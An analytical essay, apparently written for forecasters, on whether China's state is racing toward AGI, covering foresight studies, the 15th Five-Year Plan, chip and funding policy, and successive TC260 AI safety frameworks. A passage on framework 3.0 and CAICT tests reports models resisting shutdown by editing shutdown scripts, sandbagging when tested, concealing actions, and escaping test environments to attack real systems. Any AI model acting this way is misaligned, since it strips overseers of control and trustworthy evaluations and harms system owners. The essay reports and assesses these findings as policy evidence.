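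The report is weak evidence of when its contributors expect the advances it describes. Its visions include no probabilities and no dates except 2049, the centenary of the People's Republic, and it is unclear whether the contributors think superintelligence is likely or merely worth imagining. Yang Yuliang, a former president of Fudan University, called the report a "first knock on the door of the future" and hoped that detailed predictions for each field would come later.

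CGTN isn't quite right to call it the country's first comprehensive effort of this kind. In 2009, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a separate body from the Academy of Engineering, published a roadmap for information technology to 2050. Its panel expected that the new dominant technology would become clear after 2020 and that 2020 to 2035 would bring sweeping change.

洪学海 (Hong Xuehai, 2025), a researcher at the Academy's computing institute, argues in the Academy's journal that recent AI has confirmed this prediction. The timing looks good, since ChatGPT arrived in late 2022. But Hong was a member of the 2009 panel, and the prediction was broad enough that a breakthrough in simulation or network science would also have fulfilled it. The panel also relied partly on the theory that great inventions arrive in long waves, some decades apart, which gives no reason to expect AI in particular.

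### When will AI match people?

Hong also gives one of the few explicit Chinese time ranges. Hong writes that today's technology is still some distance from true AGI, but that another 10 to 20 years of work will very probably bring fundamental inventions based on major scientific breakthroughs. Counted from January 2025, the range is 2035 to 2045. It applies to the inventions, not to AGI itself. Elsewhere in the article, Hong says that models combining text, images and sound have already brought AGI to a "critical point".

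Part of Hong's argument is already dated. Hong reported that OpenAI was having trouble developing GPT-5 and that training ever larger models on text might have reached its limit, but OpenAI released GPT-5 seven months later. Hong also thought that letting models reason for longer before they answer could get round the limit, and developers have since relied heavily on that method.

There is less survey evidence. Fu (2025), in *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism*, argues that scepticism was the prevailing view, citing a survey by Chinese Academy of Sciences researchers in which most experts had negative attitudes towards the development of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Fu called this the latest survey data available in November 2025, but it was published in March 2023, before China had released its first AI chatbot, as Fu notes in a footnote. The finding should therefore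 be treated as a record of past opinion.

"Negative" is also hard to interpret. Experts may dislike large language models because they think the models are a dead end on the way to AGI, a waste of money, or dangerous. The first reason implies later dates for AGI, and the last might imply earlier ones.

Statements by individuals need the same care. Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, said in 2025 that the field was lively on the surface but chaotic in substance, and that the attention paid to large models had pushed basic research aside. Robin Li, the head of the search company Baidu, said in 2023 that repeatedly building foundation models was a huge waste of resources, and that developers should build applications on a small number of them. Baidu already had such a model, and Zhu's institute competes with large models for attention. Neither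 remark includes a date for major advances.

A gloomy view of AI this year can coexist with a dramatic view of AI in 2049. In September 2025 Tencent's research institute argued that much of the economic growth linked to AI came from investment rather than real productivity gains. Three months later it contributed to the 2049 visions.

An American survey shows how much the wording of a question matters. In early 2025, Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center surveyed nearly 300 technology experts for *Being Human in 2035* (2025). A majority expected AI to bring "deep and meaningful" or "fundamental and revolutionary" change in people's native abilities and behaviour within ten years.

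These results can't show whether Chinese or American experts expect AI to match human abilities sooner, because neither group had to say when that would happen. The Academy's organisers named a technology and asked for a year, while the American organisers named a year and asked about the effects of AI. In their main essay question, quoted in Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Essays Part II*, the American organisers asked whether people's "deepening partnership with and dependence upon AI" would have changed being human for better or worse. That wording presupposes the deepening. Someone who expects AGI in 2060 could still expect phones and chatbots to change people deeply by 2035.

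### Large language models and the fixed list

The second round of the 2035 study closed in July 2016, before Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, in June 2017. The study's list therefore can't have included the technology that has since changed AI the most, except under some broader heading. None of the topics that 安 and colleagues discuss concerns machine learning or language.

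The experts were partly right, though. They ranked big data and advanced computing at the top of the field, and large language models need vast amounts of data and computing power. An official who had followed their advice in 2017 would have funded useful things without foreseeing how they would be used. The study was meant to guide spending, so that counts as a partial success. It failed as a forecast of AI, but few people anywhere in 2016 would have avoided that failure.

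The organisers' questionnaire asked experts to name important directions missing from the list and products that might exist in 2035, and topics raised in the first round could be added to the second. In information and electronics, the whole process added one new topic. Experts are more likely to suggest something similar to a listed topic than something nobody has built. The agriculture team found that few of its topics scored high for replacing existing technology, and took this as a sign that most continued current work.

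The 2040 study is a harder test, because 周 and colleagues submitted their paper in August 2024, almost two years after ChatGPT appeared. Their discussion of AI still centres on brain-inspired computing, digital copies of the body and industrial applications, and doesn't mention large language models. Most likely, the list of technologies dates from earlier in the project, and the organisers couldn't add one without reopening the survey.

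Japan's success rate of about 70 percent doesn't answer this objection, because it covers only topics that somebody thought to list. The Japanese review contains a hint of the same problem. In information technology, and especially communications, one reason expected technologies never arrived was that a different technology had appeared and done the job instead.

A study of this kind would miss recursive self-improvement in the same way, because the organisers would include it only if they thought of it, believed it could arrive within twenty years, and wrote it down as a piece of engineering with a date. Its absence from a list of 922 topics is therefore very weak evidence about whether Chinese engineers expect it.

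The Academy of Engineering also publishes a yearly report that starts from evidence of what researchers are doing. For the latest edition, released in March 2026, analysts used influential papers, patents and science news to identify 94 fronts in engineering research and 95 in development, and they stressed AI's role in driving progress, according to Invest in Beijing's *Report highlights AI driving leap in global engineering fronts* (2026). Analysts using this method can notice an unexpected advance within a year or two, but only after somebody has published it.

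## Is the Chinese state racing to build AGI?

The Five-Year Plan's mention of AGI comes at the end of a sentence in chapter 12, in a passage about models and algorithms. The drafters encourage work on multimodal AI (systems that handle images and sound as well as text), agents, embodied AI and swarm intelligence, then add 探索通用人工智能发展路径, "explore paths for developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*". Trivium China calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. The person who opened an online discussion titled *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* thought that drafters who spend less than half a sentence of 140 pages on AGI probably don't understand what it means.

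It's also possible that the drafters understood the idea perfectly well and were writing about something else.

### What does *tongyong* mean?

*Tongyong* describes something with many uses, such as a spare part that fits several machines. According to Heide's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, translators have rendered the whole phrase as "artificial general intelligence", "general artificial intelligence" and "general-purpose artificial intelligence", depending on context. In DigiChina's forum on the plan, Johanna Costigan prefers "general-purpose" because "general" in the Chinese term refers to what people can do with the tool, while American definitions of AGI usually stress human-like intelligence.

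On Costigan's reading, the drafters asked researchers to make AI more versatile, which nearly every government wants. If they meant "AGI", China's main planning document now includes the goal of building a machine that could match people at most intellectual work.

The history of the phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng* doesn't settle the question. The State Council's 2017 AI plan listed "data-driven" *tongyong rengong zhineng* "mathematical models and theory" among its research topics. This is a topic in mathematics, and it's hard to read as a national goal. In April 2023 the Politburo said, in Heide's translation, that "importance should be attached to the development of general artificial intelligence". The South China Morning Post translated the same phrase as "artificial general intelligence".

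According to Irene and Westgarth's *Xi Talks AGI + The UK's S&T Policy Renaissance*, this was apparently the first time the phrase had appeared in a statement attributed to Xi. Lower-level officials had used it for years. In 2019 the state prosecutors' newspaper ran an opinion piece on criminal responsibility for the acts of "AGI robots", a use of the term that does sound like the American idea.

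The Politburo met five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and officials' next steps suggest they had similar systems in mind. Within weeks, Beijing's city government issued measures to promote *tongyong rengong zhineng*. Most of the provisions Heide describes concern computing power, training data and algorithms for large models. The state-run *Economic Daily* defined the term as an AI system with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability", without comparing it to people.

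By 2026 that reading was harder to sustain. In the plan's Chinese text, the sentence after the AGI clause calls for *tongyong* large models to develop alongside models for particular industries, and there the word can only mean "general-purpose". But Chinese companies were already selling general-purpose models, so when the drafters wrote about exploring paths to AGI, they probably meant something beyond current systems. They didn't say how far beyond, and the wording fits a robot that can cope with an unfamiliar kitchen about as well as a machine that can replace a scientist.

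The Beijing measures of 2023 offer a clue to what "paths" means. They called for "exploring new paths" towards *tongyong rengong zhineng* through embodied and brain-inspired systems, which are alternatives to training ever larger language models. The national drafters used nearly the same words three years later. If they meant the same thing, the clause is closer to a request for several lines of research than to an order to catch up with OpenAI.

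Concordia AI reads the plan in a similar way. Its newsletter analysis, *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*, says that "exploring pathways" implies neither a near date for AGI nor confidence in one route. Costigan adds that the premier's annual work report, published at the same session, didn't mention AGI. The subject wasn't urgent enough for the one-year document, though it merited inclusion in the five-year plan.

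### The case that AGI is a state aim

Matthew Johnson gives the fullest argument on the other side in the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, published in October 2025, before the Five-Year Plan. Johnson traces Beijing's strategy from the 2017 plan, through Politburo sessions on AI in 2018 and 2025, to AI Plus. In 2018 Xi urged scientists to enter the "uncharted zones" of AI. In 2025, three months after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, Xi told the Politburo to seize the moment and win the advantage. Johnson argues that calling Chinese policy "application-first" is incomplete because the Party wants both wide use of AI, which brings growth and legitimacy, and frontier breakthroughs, which bring control over the technology.

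A government does not have to choose between AI applications and frontier research. Companies can fund that research with revenue from ordinary products, and Xi Jinping asked for breakthroughs in basic theory in 2025.

The textual evidence is much weaker. In machine learning, a system generalises when it performs well on data it wasn't trained on, as a good spam filter does, but Johnson reads a line in the 2017 plan about "strong generalization capabilities" as a step towards AGI. Johnson also concluded from the industry ministry's discussion of "general large models" in June 2025 that AGI had entered national industrial strategy. Johnson says that Xi's 2018 speech presupposed AGI ambitions "even if the term itself was not used".

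The term AGI wasn't used in 2025 either. Xinhua's official summary, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), reports that Xi asked for AI that is "strongly oriented toward applications". Helen Toner of CSET pointed out in a DigiChina forum that the summary mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. If Concordia AI is right that the Five-Year Plan was the first major national policy document to use the term since the 2023 readout, AI Plus can't name AGI as a goal. A reader who infers an AGI goal from documents that don't mention AGI will infer one from any Chinese document on AI, and so can't learn much from them.

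Johnson's stronger evidence comes from institutions. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) opened in 2020 with support from the city and from the science and education ministries. It says it aims to build agents with people's core mental abilities. According to its own brochure, in 2023 it set up a national key laboratory with Peking University and, with the education ministry's backing, started a programme to train specialists. A year later it presented Tong Tong, a simulated little girl that it calls the world's first general intelligent agent, and the city government mentioned the project in its annual work report.

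This is state support for AGI in roughly the English sense of the term. However, BIGAI's director, Zhu Songchun, complains that large language models have crowded out basic research. The state is funding a critic of the American method to look for a different one, which is a reasonable hedge but a slow approach if the goal is to reach AGI first.

Other local programmes use the same name for more ordinary work:

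- Inner Mongolia held a *tongyong rengong zhineng* competition in December 2023 that drew more than 120 companies, and opened a centre for combining the technology with industry.
- Anhui province had a three-year action plan and a contest with over 300 teams, whose winners could get subsidies if they set up locally.
- Shanghai's programme of April 2025 named embodied, scientific, spatial, group and brain-inspired intelligence as subfields.

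For Inner Mongolia and Anhui at least, "general-purpose AI" is a more natural translation than "AGI". Provincial officials were trying to attract companies, and the Chinese phrase was fashionable.

Timing slightly strengthens the case that the Chinese state aims to build AGI. One participant in the online discussion argued that the Five-Year Plan matters more than the 2017 plan because provincial leaders' promotions usually depend on it, and predicted that more concrete policies would follow within months. There is little sign of these policies so far. Chongqing issued an AI plan in July 2026 to carry out the national plan, and it opens with goals for industry size and adoption.

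### The case that it is not

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and the independent researcher Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China in 2025 that China "does not appear to be racing towards AGI". They wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers saw current methods as a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it. The leadership hadn't made AGI a national priority, and nobody had found signs of a major investment modelled on the Manhattan Project. In their view the real race was between American companies, which used the prospect of Chinese AGI to argue against regulation.

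Their article predates the Five-Year Plan, and parts of it are out of date. The advisers' doubts, reported in 2025, are weak evidence of what they think now, after so much progress. The claim that only American companies are racing also needs changing. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Chinese developers were trying to close the gap with Anthropic on self-improving AI. Zhipu, a Beijing company, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). The same writer has the impression that Chinese AI companies now take AGI seriously but mostly don't yet think in terms of superintelligence.

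The claim about the state has held up better. American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*, from summer 2026, describes three Chinese views of where AI is going. The heads of the model developers Zhipu and Moonshot say their mission is to reach AGI by scaling, which means training larger language models with more data and computing power. Supporters of embodied AI think machines have to learn from the physical world. The third view, perhaps the most influential in policy, is that AI is something like electricity, and the gains go to whoever finds good uses for it. The central government hasn't chosen among these views and supports work on all of them.

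Several of the Five-Year Plan's measures would be strange choices for a government running a crash programme. Ben Murphy of CSET notes in DigiChina's forum that the drafters want leading companies to have more freedom to choose technical routes, partners and spending on state-funded projects. Charles Sun of Yale, in the same forum, says the state uses purchasing rules and subsidies to make its preferred choices the cheapest, rather than directing firms to build specific models.

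Under that arrangement, the state could still choose to race. Sun adds that companies face serious consequences for misreading Beijing's direction, so Zhipu or DeepSeek would probably cooperate quickly if the leadership decided to try to reach AGI first. A forecaster who asks only whether the state is racing today may miss how quickly it could start.

### Competing for the lead

Chinese leaders openly want to win a strategic competition. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, writing in the same forum, finds that the Five-Year Plan and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan have much in common. The drafters of both treat AI as central to strategic competition and want to speed it up. The Chinese drafters write of storming fortified positions and winning the strategic initiative in "fierce international competition".

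The plan's phrase about fierce international competition comes from its opening survey of China's situation, where it refers to the whole economy. In chapter 13, which deals with AI itself, the plan aims to seize the commanding heights of AI's *industrial applications*.

MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports that China has pledged "extraordinary measures" to become a leader in AI, quantum technology and other fields. In the plan's Chinese text, the chapter on core technologies applies these measures to chips, machine tools, advanced instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. The list ends with "and other key fields", so it doesn't exclude AI, but the drafters put AI in the next section, under strategic planning for frontier science. They apply the word "extraordinary" directly to AI only once, when they ask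 universities to add degree courses in it.

A government racing for AGI believes that whoever builds it first will gain an advantage others can't overcome, so arriving six months late means losing. A government competing for economic and technological leadership can arrive late and still win on price and scale, as China did in much of manufacturing. American Affairs expects China to try this again with AI. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, finds Chinese officials focused on widespread domestic use that they can monitor and steer. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as racing "along other axes of progress" and attributes this to both Beijing's policy and the industry's constraints.

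The Chinese government's support for open models is evidence that it isn't racing to build AGI. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot publish the weights of many of their models, the numbers that make a trained model work, so anyone can download and build on them. In March 2026 the premier praised this practice in the annual work report and promised to support it. If the government believed that the first country to build AGI would gain a decisive advantage, it would have good reason to stop its companies from sharing their progress with rivals. The evidence isn't conclusive, because open release is also a sensible way for a company that is behind to win users, and Chorzempa notes that nothing in the plan prevents companies from closing their models later. If Beijing began to restrict open releases of the best models, the case for a race would become noticeably stronger.

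### Money and chips

Budgets are more reliable evidence of the state's priorities than slogans. The National AI Industry Investment Fund started with 60 billion yuan (8.2 billion dollars), and provinces that want its money usually have to add their own. In January 2025 the state-owned Bank of China announced plans for 1 trillion yuan of funding for the AI industry, from chips to applications. These sums are large but cover a whole industry, while American companies are putting hundreds of billions of dollars into the pursuit of AGI, according to Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke.

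Local subsidies show more clearly what officials are paying for. Many cities issue vouchers that typically cover 30 to 60 percent of the cost of renting computing power. Beijing refunds 40 percent if the chips are Chinese and 30 percent if they're foreign. Hangzhou, where DeepSeek and Alibaba are based, pays a company 1 million yuan for making a model open source and 5 million yuan for a product with uses in manufacturing or heavy industry.

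China is also short of computing power. Guizhou, one of the national data-centre hubs, has more than fifty data centres. Their combined capacity for the simpler calculations common in AI roughly equals that of 47,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to American Affairs. That is about a quarter of what Elon Musk's xAI has at its Colossus site in Memphis. Chinese cloud companies have made up some of the shortfall by using data centres in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia.

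Since 19 November 2026, an American rule targeting this practice has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026). This is a worst-case estimate, and the rule is too recent for anyone to have measured its effect.

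China's chip programme is weak evidence either way on whether the state is racing to build AGI. A chip shortage could be holding back a government that wants to race, and such a government would put chips first, as Beijing is doing. But the extraordinary measures and the reported subsidies of up to 500 billion yuan would look the same whether the leadership wanted AGI, secure chip supplies for its car factories, or both.

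How officials allocate the chips they have is better evidence. A government short of computing power and racing to build AGI would give most of it to one or two laboratories. Chinese cities instead spread computing vouchers across many firms and compete to be the most generous. In July 2025 Xi complained about the duplication and asked whether every province had to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. Moonshot's reported dependence on foreign data centres also suggests that the state is not racing, because a state racing through its companies would have found enough computing power at home for one of the best of them.

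### What would a crash programme look like?

The plan's drafters ask people to explore AGI, but they use stronger language for chips, where they want a crash effort. For chips, they ask for "decisive" breakthroughs along the whole production chain, a special system for assigning skilled people to major tasks, and contests in which several teams attack the same problem.

A state-led crash programme for AGI would probably leave most of the following signs, though it wouldn't need all of them.

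| Sign | Public evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A goal with a date | None; the plan's AGI clause has no date |
| One body with power over companies and laboratories | None for AGI; the NDRC coordinates AI Plus, which is about adoption |
| A budget for AGI itself | None; the main funds cover the whole AI industry |
| Chips concentrated in a few laboratories | None; vouchers go to many firms, and the largest clusters are still under study |
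| Leading researchers moved into a shared project | None; companies compete, and BIGAI follows its own approach |
| Limits on publishing models and research | None at national level; the premier has promised support for open models |

A secret programme is possible, and military laboratories would be an obvious place for one. Secrecy would explain why the table is empty, but some of these signs are hard to hide. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of advanced chips and a great deal of electricity, and people tend to notice when well-known researchers stop publishing and leave their companies. A small secret project to study methods could easily escape notice, but one large enough to overtake the American companies would be much harder to conceal, especially in a country with so few chips to spare.

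The evidence therefore suggests that the Chinese government is competing hard in AI, funding some AGI research and keeping the option of doing more, but is not already running a crash programme. This judgement is about 2026, and a decision by a few people in the Politburo could overturn it within months. American Affairs notes that some officials may already be taking superintelligence seriously. If China's leaders came to believe in it, they might decide either to race or to slow down.

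The American licence rule will provide an early test of whether Beijing is racing to build AGI. If Chinese companies lose access to computing power abroad, Beijing will have to decide who gets the chips at home. Larger vouchers for everyone would continue its current policy. If it gave one or two laboratories first claim on the national data-centre hubs, forecasters should give that far more weight than the half-sentence in the plan.

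## Which AI risks do official Chinese texts warn about?

Officials who fear losing control of AI have a reason not to race for it, or a reason to race if they fear someone else will get there first. The fullest official list of AI risks is the non-binding Safety Governance Framework, which the standards committee TC260 has issued every September since 2024. The committee brought in state institutes, research bodies and companies for the latest version, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), so it is a fair guide to what a large group of Chinese officials and specialists can agree to worry about. Each version has much the same layout, which makes additions easy to see.

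### Three versions of one list

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) divides AI risks into two classes. Inherent risks come from the technology itself, such as biased training data or a hidden backdoor in a software library, while application risks come from how people use it. The last of its 26 listed risks is that AI could become uncontrollable "in the future", with systems that gather resources, copy themselves, become self-aware and try to take control from people. None of the framework's technical countermeasures deals with this risk directly. The closest is a request for efficient emergency controls on AI in government departments and critical infrastructure.

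In September 2025, version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework added a class of derivative risks, meaning AI's wider effects on society and the environment. *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from SESEC, a project that posts a European standards expert to China, gives job losses, energy demand and harm to education as examples. China Daily reported that the framework also adopted a new principle on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes a new appendix on trustworthy AI, in which human control comes first. Under the appendix, people are to keep the final decision, and developers should consider circuit breakers and one-click controls for extreme situations.

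The table compares these two with TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026).

| | 1.0 (2024) | 2.0 (2025) | 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk classes | Inherent and application | Adds derivative | The same three |
| Loss of control | Last of 26 risks, placed in the future | A governing principle, with circuit breakers as a remedy | Principle kept; reports of models resisting shutdown; warning about self-improvement |
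| Weapons misuse | AI could help non-experts make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons | Extremists could get weapons knowledge out of AI systems | Call for shared rules on catastrophic risks; warning about autonomous cyber weapons |
| Open models | Only as flaws passed on when developers reuse a model | Flaws spread; criminals can train malicious models | Users can remove safeguards and nobody can repair every copy; closed models criticised too |
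| Agents | No separate heading | No separate heading | Own heading with four risks, and a nine-page annex |
| Grading of risks | Proposed in general terms | Five levels, from low to extremely serious | Measures matched to the level of risk |

The scheme grades a risk by where people use the AI system, how intelligent the system is and how widely they use it. Two of these three factors depend on use, so the scheme suits a hospital tool or a popular chatbot better than an unreleased model, which could be extremely capable and have hardly any users.

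The treatment of weapons changed less between versions 1.0 and 2.0 than it seems. Sheehan and Singer call version 2.0 perhaps the most detailed acknowledgment by the Chinese government that training a modern AI system gives it dual-use knowledge, meaning knowledge with both peaceful and military uses. But one remedy they quote, keeping sensitive material on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of the training data, was already in version 1.0. The call for common guidelines on catastrophic risks is more significant. Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, cite it as evidence that TC260 recognizes the two routes to catastrophe they discuss, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control.

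In November 2025 the State Council's information office published a white paper on arms control that called the risks from AI combined with dual-use chemicals "increasingly prominent". Its sections on nuclear, biological and cyber threats don't mention AI. Concordia AI, in its newsletter AI Safety in China, thought this was the first central government policy document to single out the chemical risk. It suggested that the drafters may simply have wanted to draw attention to a workshop on AI and chemical safety that China had recently co-hosted with the international chemical weapons watchdog.

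### What the drafters added in 2026

The preface to version 3.0 opens with a sentence copied without quotation marks from a speech Xi gave in July 2026. Later, after remarks on agents and cyberattacks, the preface says that AI already shows a "self-accelerating" tendency, in which models and algorithms learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves. This sentence does not seem to be copied from Xi. The preface also raises the question of whether the speed and direction of change will go beyond what people can foresee and control, and calls for attention and vigilance.

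AI Plus and the Five-Year Plan don't discuss recursive self-improvement. But six months after the legislature approved the Five-Year Plan, a committee working under the internet regulator said the process had begun.

The sentence is limited as evidence. The drafters don't say how fast the improvement is or when it might matter. Their wording could cover programmers who use AI to write training code, which is far from AI running its own research. None of the five principles right after the preface mentions self-improvement.

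The drafters are more concrete about misbehaving models. A box on unexpected behaviour describes models that refused to stop when users told them to, and that altered or disabled their shutdown scripts. Other models noticed they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done. Some broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems to get a better score. They warn that such behaviour could defeat safety limits and undermine the tests.

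The 2024 list put loss of control 26th, grouped with ethical problems such as discrimination. The current list puts unexpected behaviour by models fourth, in the same group as factual errors and attacks by hackers, and treats it as a present defect in the technology that engineers should fix. The more extreme idea, AI that escapes human control altogether, remains among the derivative risks.

The drafters credit industry reports for these cases, so they may be relying on foreign companies' disclosures, and forecasters will need to decide how much weight that evidence deserves. Some Chinese researchers have also run their own tests. In Xinhua's *AI越界警示* (2026), Hu Naying of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, writes that CAICT researchers tried to reproduce the behaviour and that, under particular test conditions,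 some leading models exceeded their permissions and attacked real systems.

Hu cautions that the incidents don't prove that AI is generally out of control or conscious. Some of the tests ran without the protections that companies build into public products, and looking up published test answers does far less harm than breaking into a working system. Hu adds that behaviour resembling deception can cause real damage even without human-like intention behind it. Hu worries most that safeguards have fallen behind AI's abilities, and that there is only limited time to catch up before the problem spreads.

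Agents are the largest addition. The drafters gave them a separate heading with four risks: permissions, planning, the use of outside tools, and memory. They also added an annex on managing agents, which takes up nine of the 47 pages before the acknowledgements. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, explained the change on the state television programme *新闻1+1* (2026). Wen said that since late 2025 large models had gone from answering questions to carrying out tasks, so their online actions can now affect the physical world.

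The section on cyberattacks also has a new emphasis. Like the 2024 text, it warns that criminals could use AI to attack networks, but it adds that an agent given a legitimate task might decide by itself to attack a system that stands in its way, and that a serious case could cause large-scale incidents without warning. It also warns that countries are developing AI at different speeds and that this will upset the balance of cyber defences. This seems to refer to the American lead, though the text names no country.

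### Innovation first

Despite all this, version 3.0 still calls the innovative development of AI the "first priority", as the 2024 version did. It also recommends that regulators use sandboxes, which are supervised trials where companies can make mistakes without the usual penalties. CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) quotes an official saying that sandboxes give innovators room for error.

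Wen denied that safety rules would hold back innovation, arguing that an unsafe innovation does too much damage to count as a real one. That argument works for a faulty car, which buyers will reject, but a company can profit for years from a model that is slightly more likely than its rivals to do something terrible. Wen's more practical point was that regulators should match their demands to the level of risk, which is the purpose of the grading scheme.

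The texts also list foreign export controls as a danger. Most likely no Western company would put these in a safety framework, but they fit easily under *anquan*, which covers both safety and security. The 2024 text warned that "certain countries" might cut off supplies of chips, software and tools. The 2026 text said these countries were doing so, and added services to the list. "Services" may refer to cloud computing, or to AI models that American companies don't let people in China use.

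The drafters had to be careful about open models because the premier had promised six months earlier to support them. They admit that users can remove an open model's safeguards and that its developer can't repair the copies already in circulation. They also criticize closed models because their developers design the safety rules alone, outsiders can't easily check those rules, and users can't adjust them. These complaints are reasonable, but they also suit a country whose companies openly release many of their best models. If the danger is a terrorist seeking help with a chemical weapon, a model whose safeguards anyone can remove is still the more serious problem.

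### What Xi has said

Xi's public remarks on AI risk are short. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, he repeated the Politburo session's call for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and was more explicit about the danger. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes him in English as saying that AI is "advancing at a staggering speed" and that people must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

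MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American nonprofit that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. It compiled Chinese statements to show that Beijing is willing to coordinate, so its staff picked the strongest ones. Xinhua's commentary on the speech, which 求是网 reprinted the next day, would have given readers in China a milder impression. It lists four points, with openness and innovation first and safety second. The commentator writes that AI should be a trusted tool and stay "safe and controllable", but doesn't use the phrase "loss of control".

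Chinese officials often say that technology should be "controllable", and they may mean little more than that it should work properly and be in Chinese hands. Xi's phrase "forestall loss of control" is harder to read that way, though he didn't say what kind of loss of control he meant or whether AI might threaten human survival.

The commentary summarises Xi as asking people to take seriously the "inherent and derivative" risks of AI. These are the names of two of TC260's three risk classes, and the derivative class was only a year old at the time. Both words are common in official Chinese, so the match could be a coincidence. If it isn't, Xi's speechwriters were using the committee's vocabulary, and the framework matters more than its modest rank suggests.

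Xi's July wording certainly influenced version 3.0 in turn. The fifth principle of that version, issued in September, is based on his wording and repeats his list of laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Xi's return to the subject is better evidence of lasting concern than this copying. He spoke in stronger terms fifteen months after the Politburo session, following a year of intense official effort to spread AI through the economy.

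### One sentence in *Qiushi*

The most alarming warning in these documents comes from Qing Yuan's *Qiushi* essay of 16 November 2026. Qing Yuan writes that leading models already show signs of breaking away from human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect, and major safety risks might even arise that threaten human survival.

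Its place in the essay matters. Qing Yuan begins with four difficulties for the global governance of AI:

- The technology changes too quickly for rules to keep up.
- The risks cross borders.
- The gap between rich and poor countries is growing.
- Countries disagree about values.

Qing Yuan raises the possible end of humanity near the end of the passage on borders, after discussing faked recordings of politicians, AI-assisted attacks on city water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. The essay then concludes that no country can handle such risks alone. The warning is thus one step in an argument for international institutions, and the essay's later proposals are about those institutions.

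The warning may still be sincere. People who want cooperation tend to mention the dangers that require it, and a writer who thought the idea absurd could have made the same argument using only deepfakes and power cuts. But nothing in the essay suggests that survival should take precedence over other goals. Qing Yuan wants governments to give industry reasonable room to experiment and to set safety limits that nobody may cross, and ends by comparing AI to a fine horse that people must learn to ride.

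According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who has followed Chinese AI policy for years, calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. But jacquesthibs adds that some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that it does not call for slowing down.

The translation of *zhineng baofa* (智能爆发) as "intelligence explosion" is also uncertain. In English, the phrase is a technical term for runaway self-improvement. Some Chinese readers take the Chinese term more loosely, as a burst of intelligence, which might mean only that AI is getting better very fast. Qing Yuan probably means the technical sense when warning of an intelligence explosion in which AI acquires its own goals. Elsewhere in the essay, Qing Yuan describes AI as able to improve through its own repeated revisions, and says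 that advanced agents already show signs of continual self-evolution, with limits that existing tests can't easily predict.

Sheehan's judgement looks right, but the warning was less of a surprise than it seemed to Western readers. Chinese experts and officials had been using similar words for over a year:

- In September 2025 Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory wrote on the internet regulator's website that version 2.0 was meant to protect the long-term survival of humanity, among other things.
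- In November 2025 an expert report for the World Internet Conference, which the regulator organises, warned that AI posed risks to "even human survival". Zeng Yi, the Beijing safety researcher, led it with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge.
- In September 2026 the drafters of version 3.0 promised timely measures against risks to "human survival and development". The equivalent passage in 2024 had stopped at national security, the public interest and individual rights.

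The last of these is weaker than it sounds, because "survival and development" is a stock phrase in Chinese and can refer to people's welfare in general. Even so, the idea moved from an expert's commentary to the Party's main theory journal in fourteen months. Experts were mainly responsible for this. Concordia AI's newsletter noted in 2025 that the official summaries of the World Internet Conference's opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and left out its safety, whatever the expert report contained.

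*Qiushi* appears twice a month, and the essay ran in its regular mid-November issue, three days before Xi met President Trump in Shenzhen, where, Trump said afterwards, they agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. The editors may have chosen the subject with the summit in mind, but AI governance had been in the news since Xi's speech in July, which could also explain the choice.

Party journals have published differing views on the matter. Five months earlier, *Hongqi Wengao*, a sister publication of *Qiushi*, printed an essay by Yang Jianlei, also carried on 求是网. Yang argues that AI is a tool without consciousness or values of its own, not a mysterious "digital life" or an all-powerful black box, and that panic about machines replacing people is a misunderstanding that could lead to strategic mistakes. Yang worries instead about China's dependence on foreign training chips and software, and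 its habit of following other countries' ideas.

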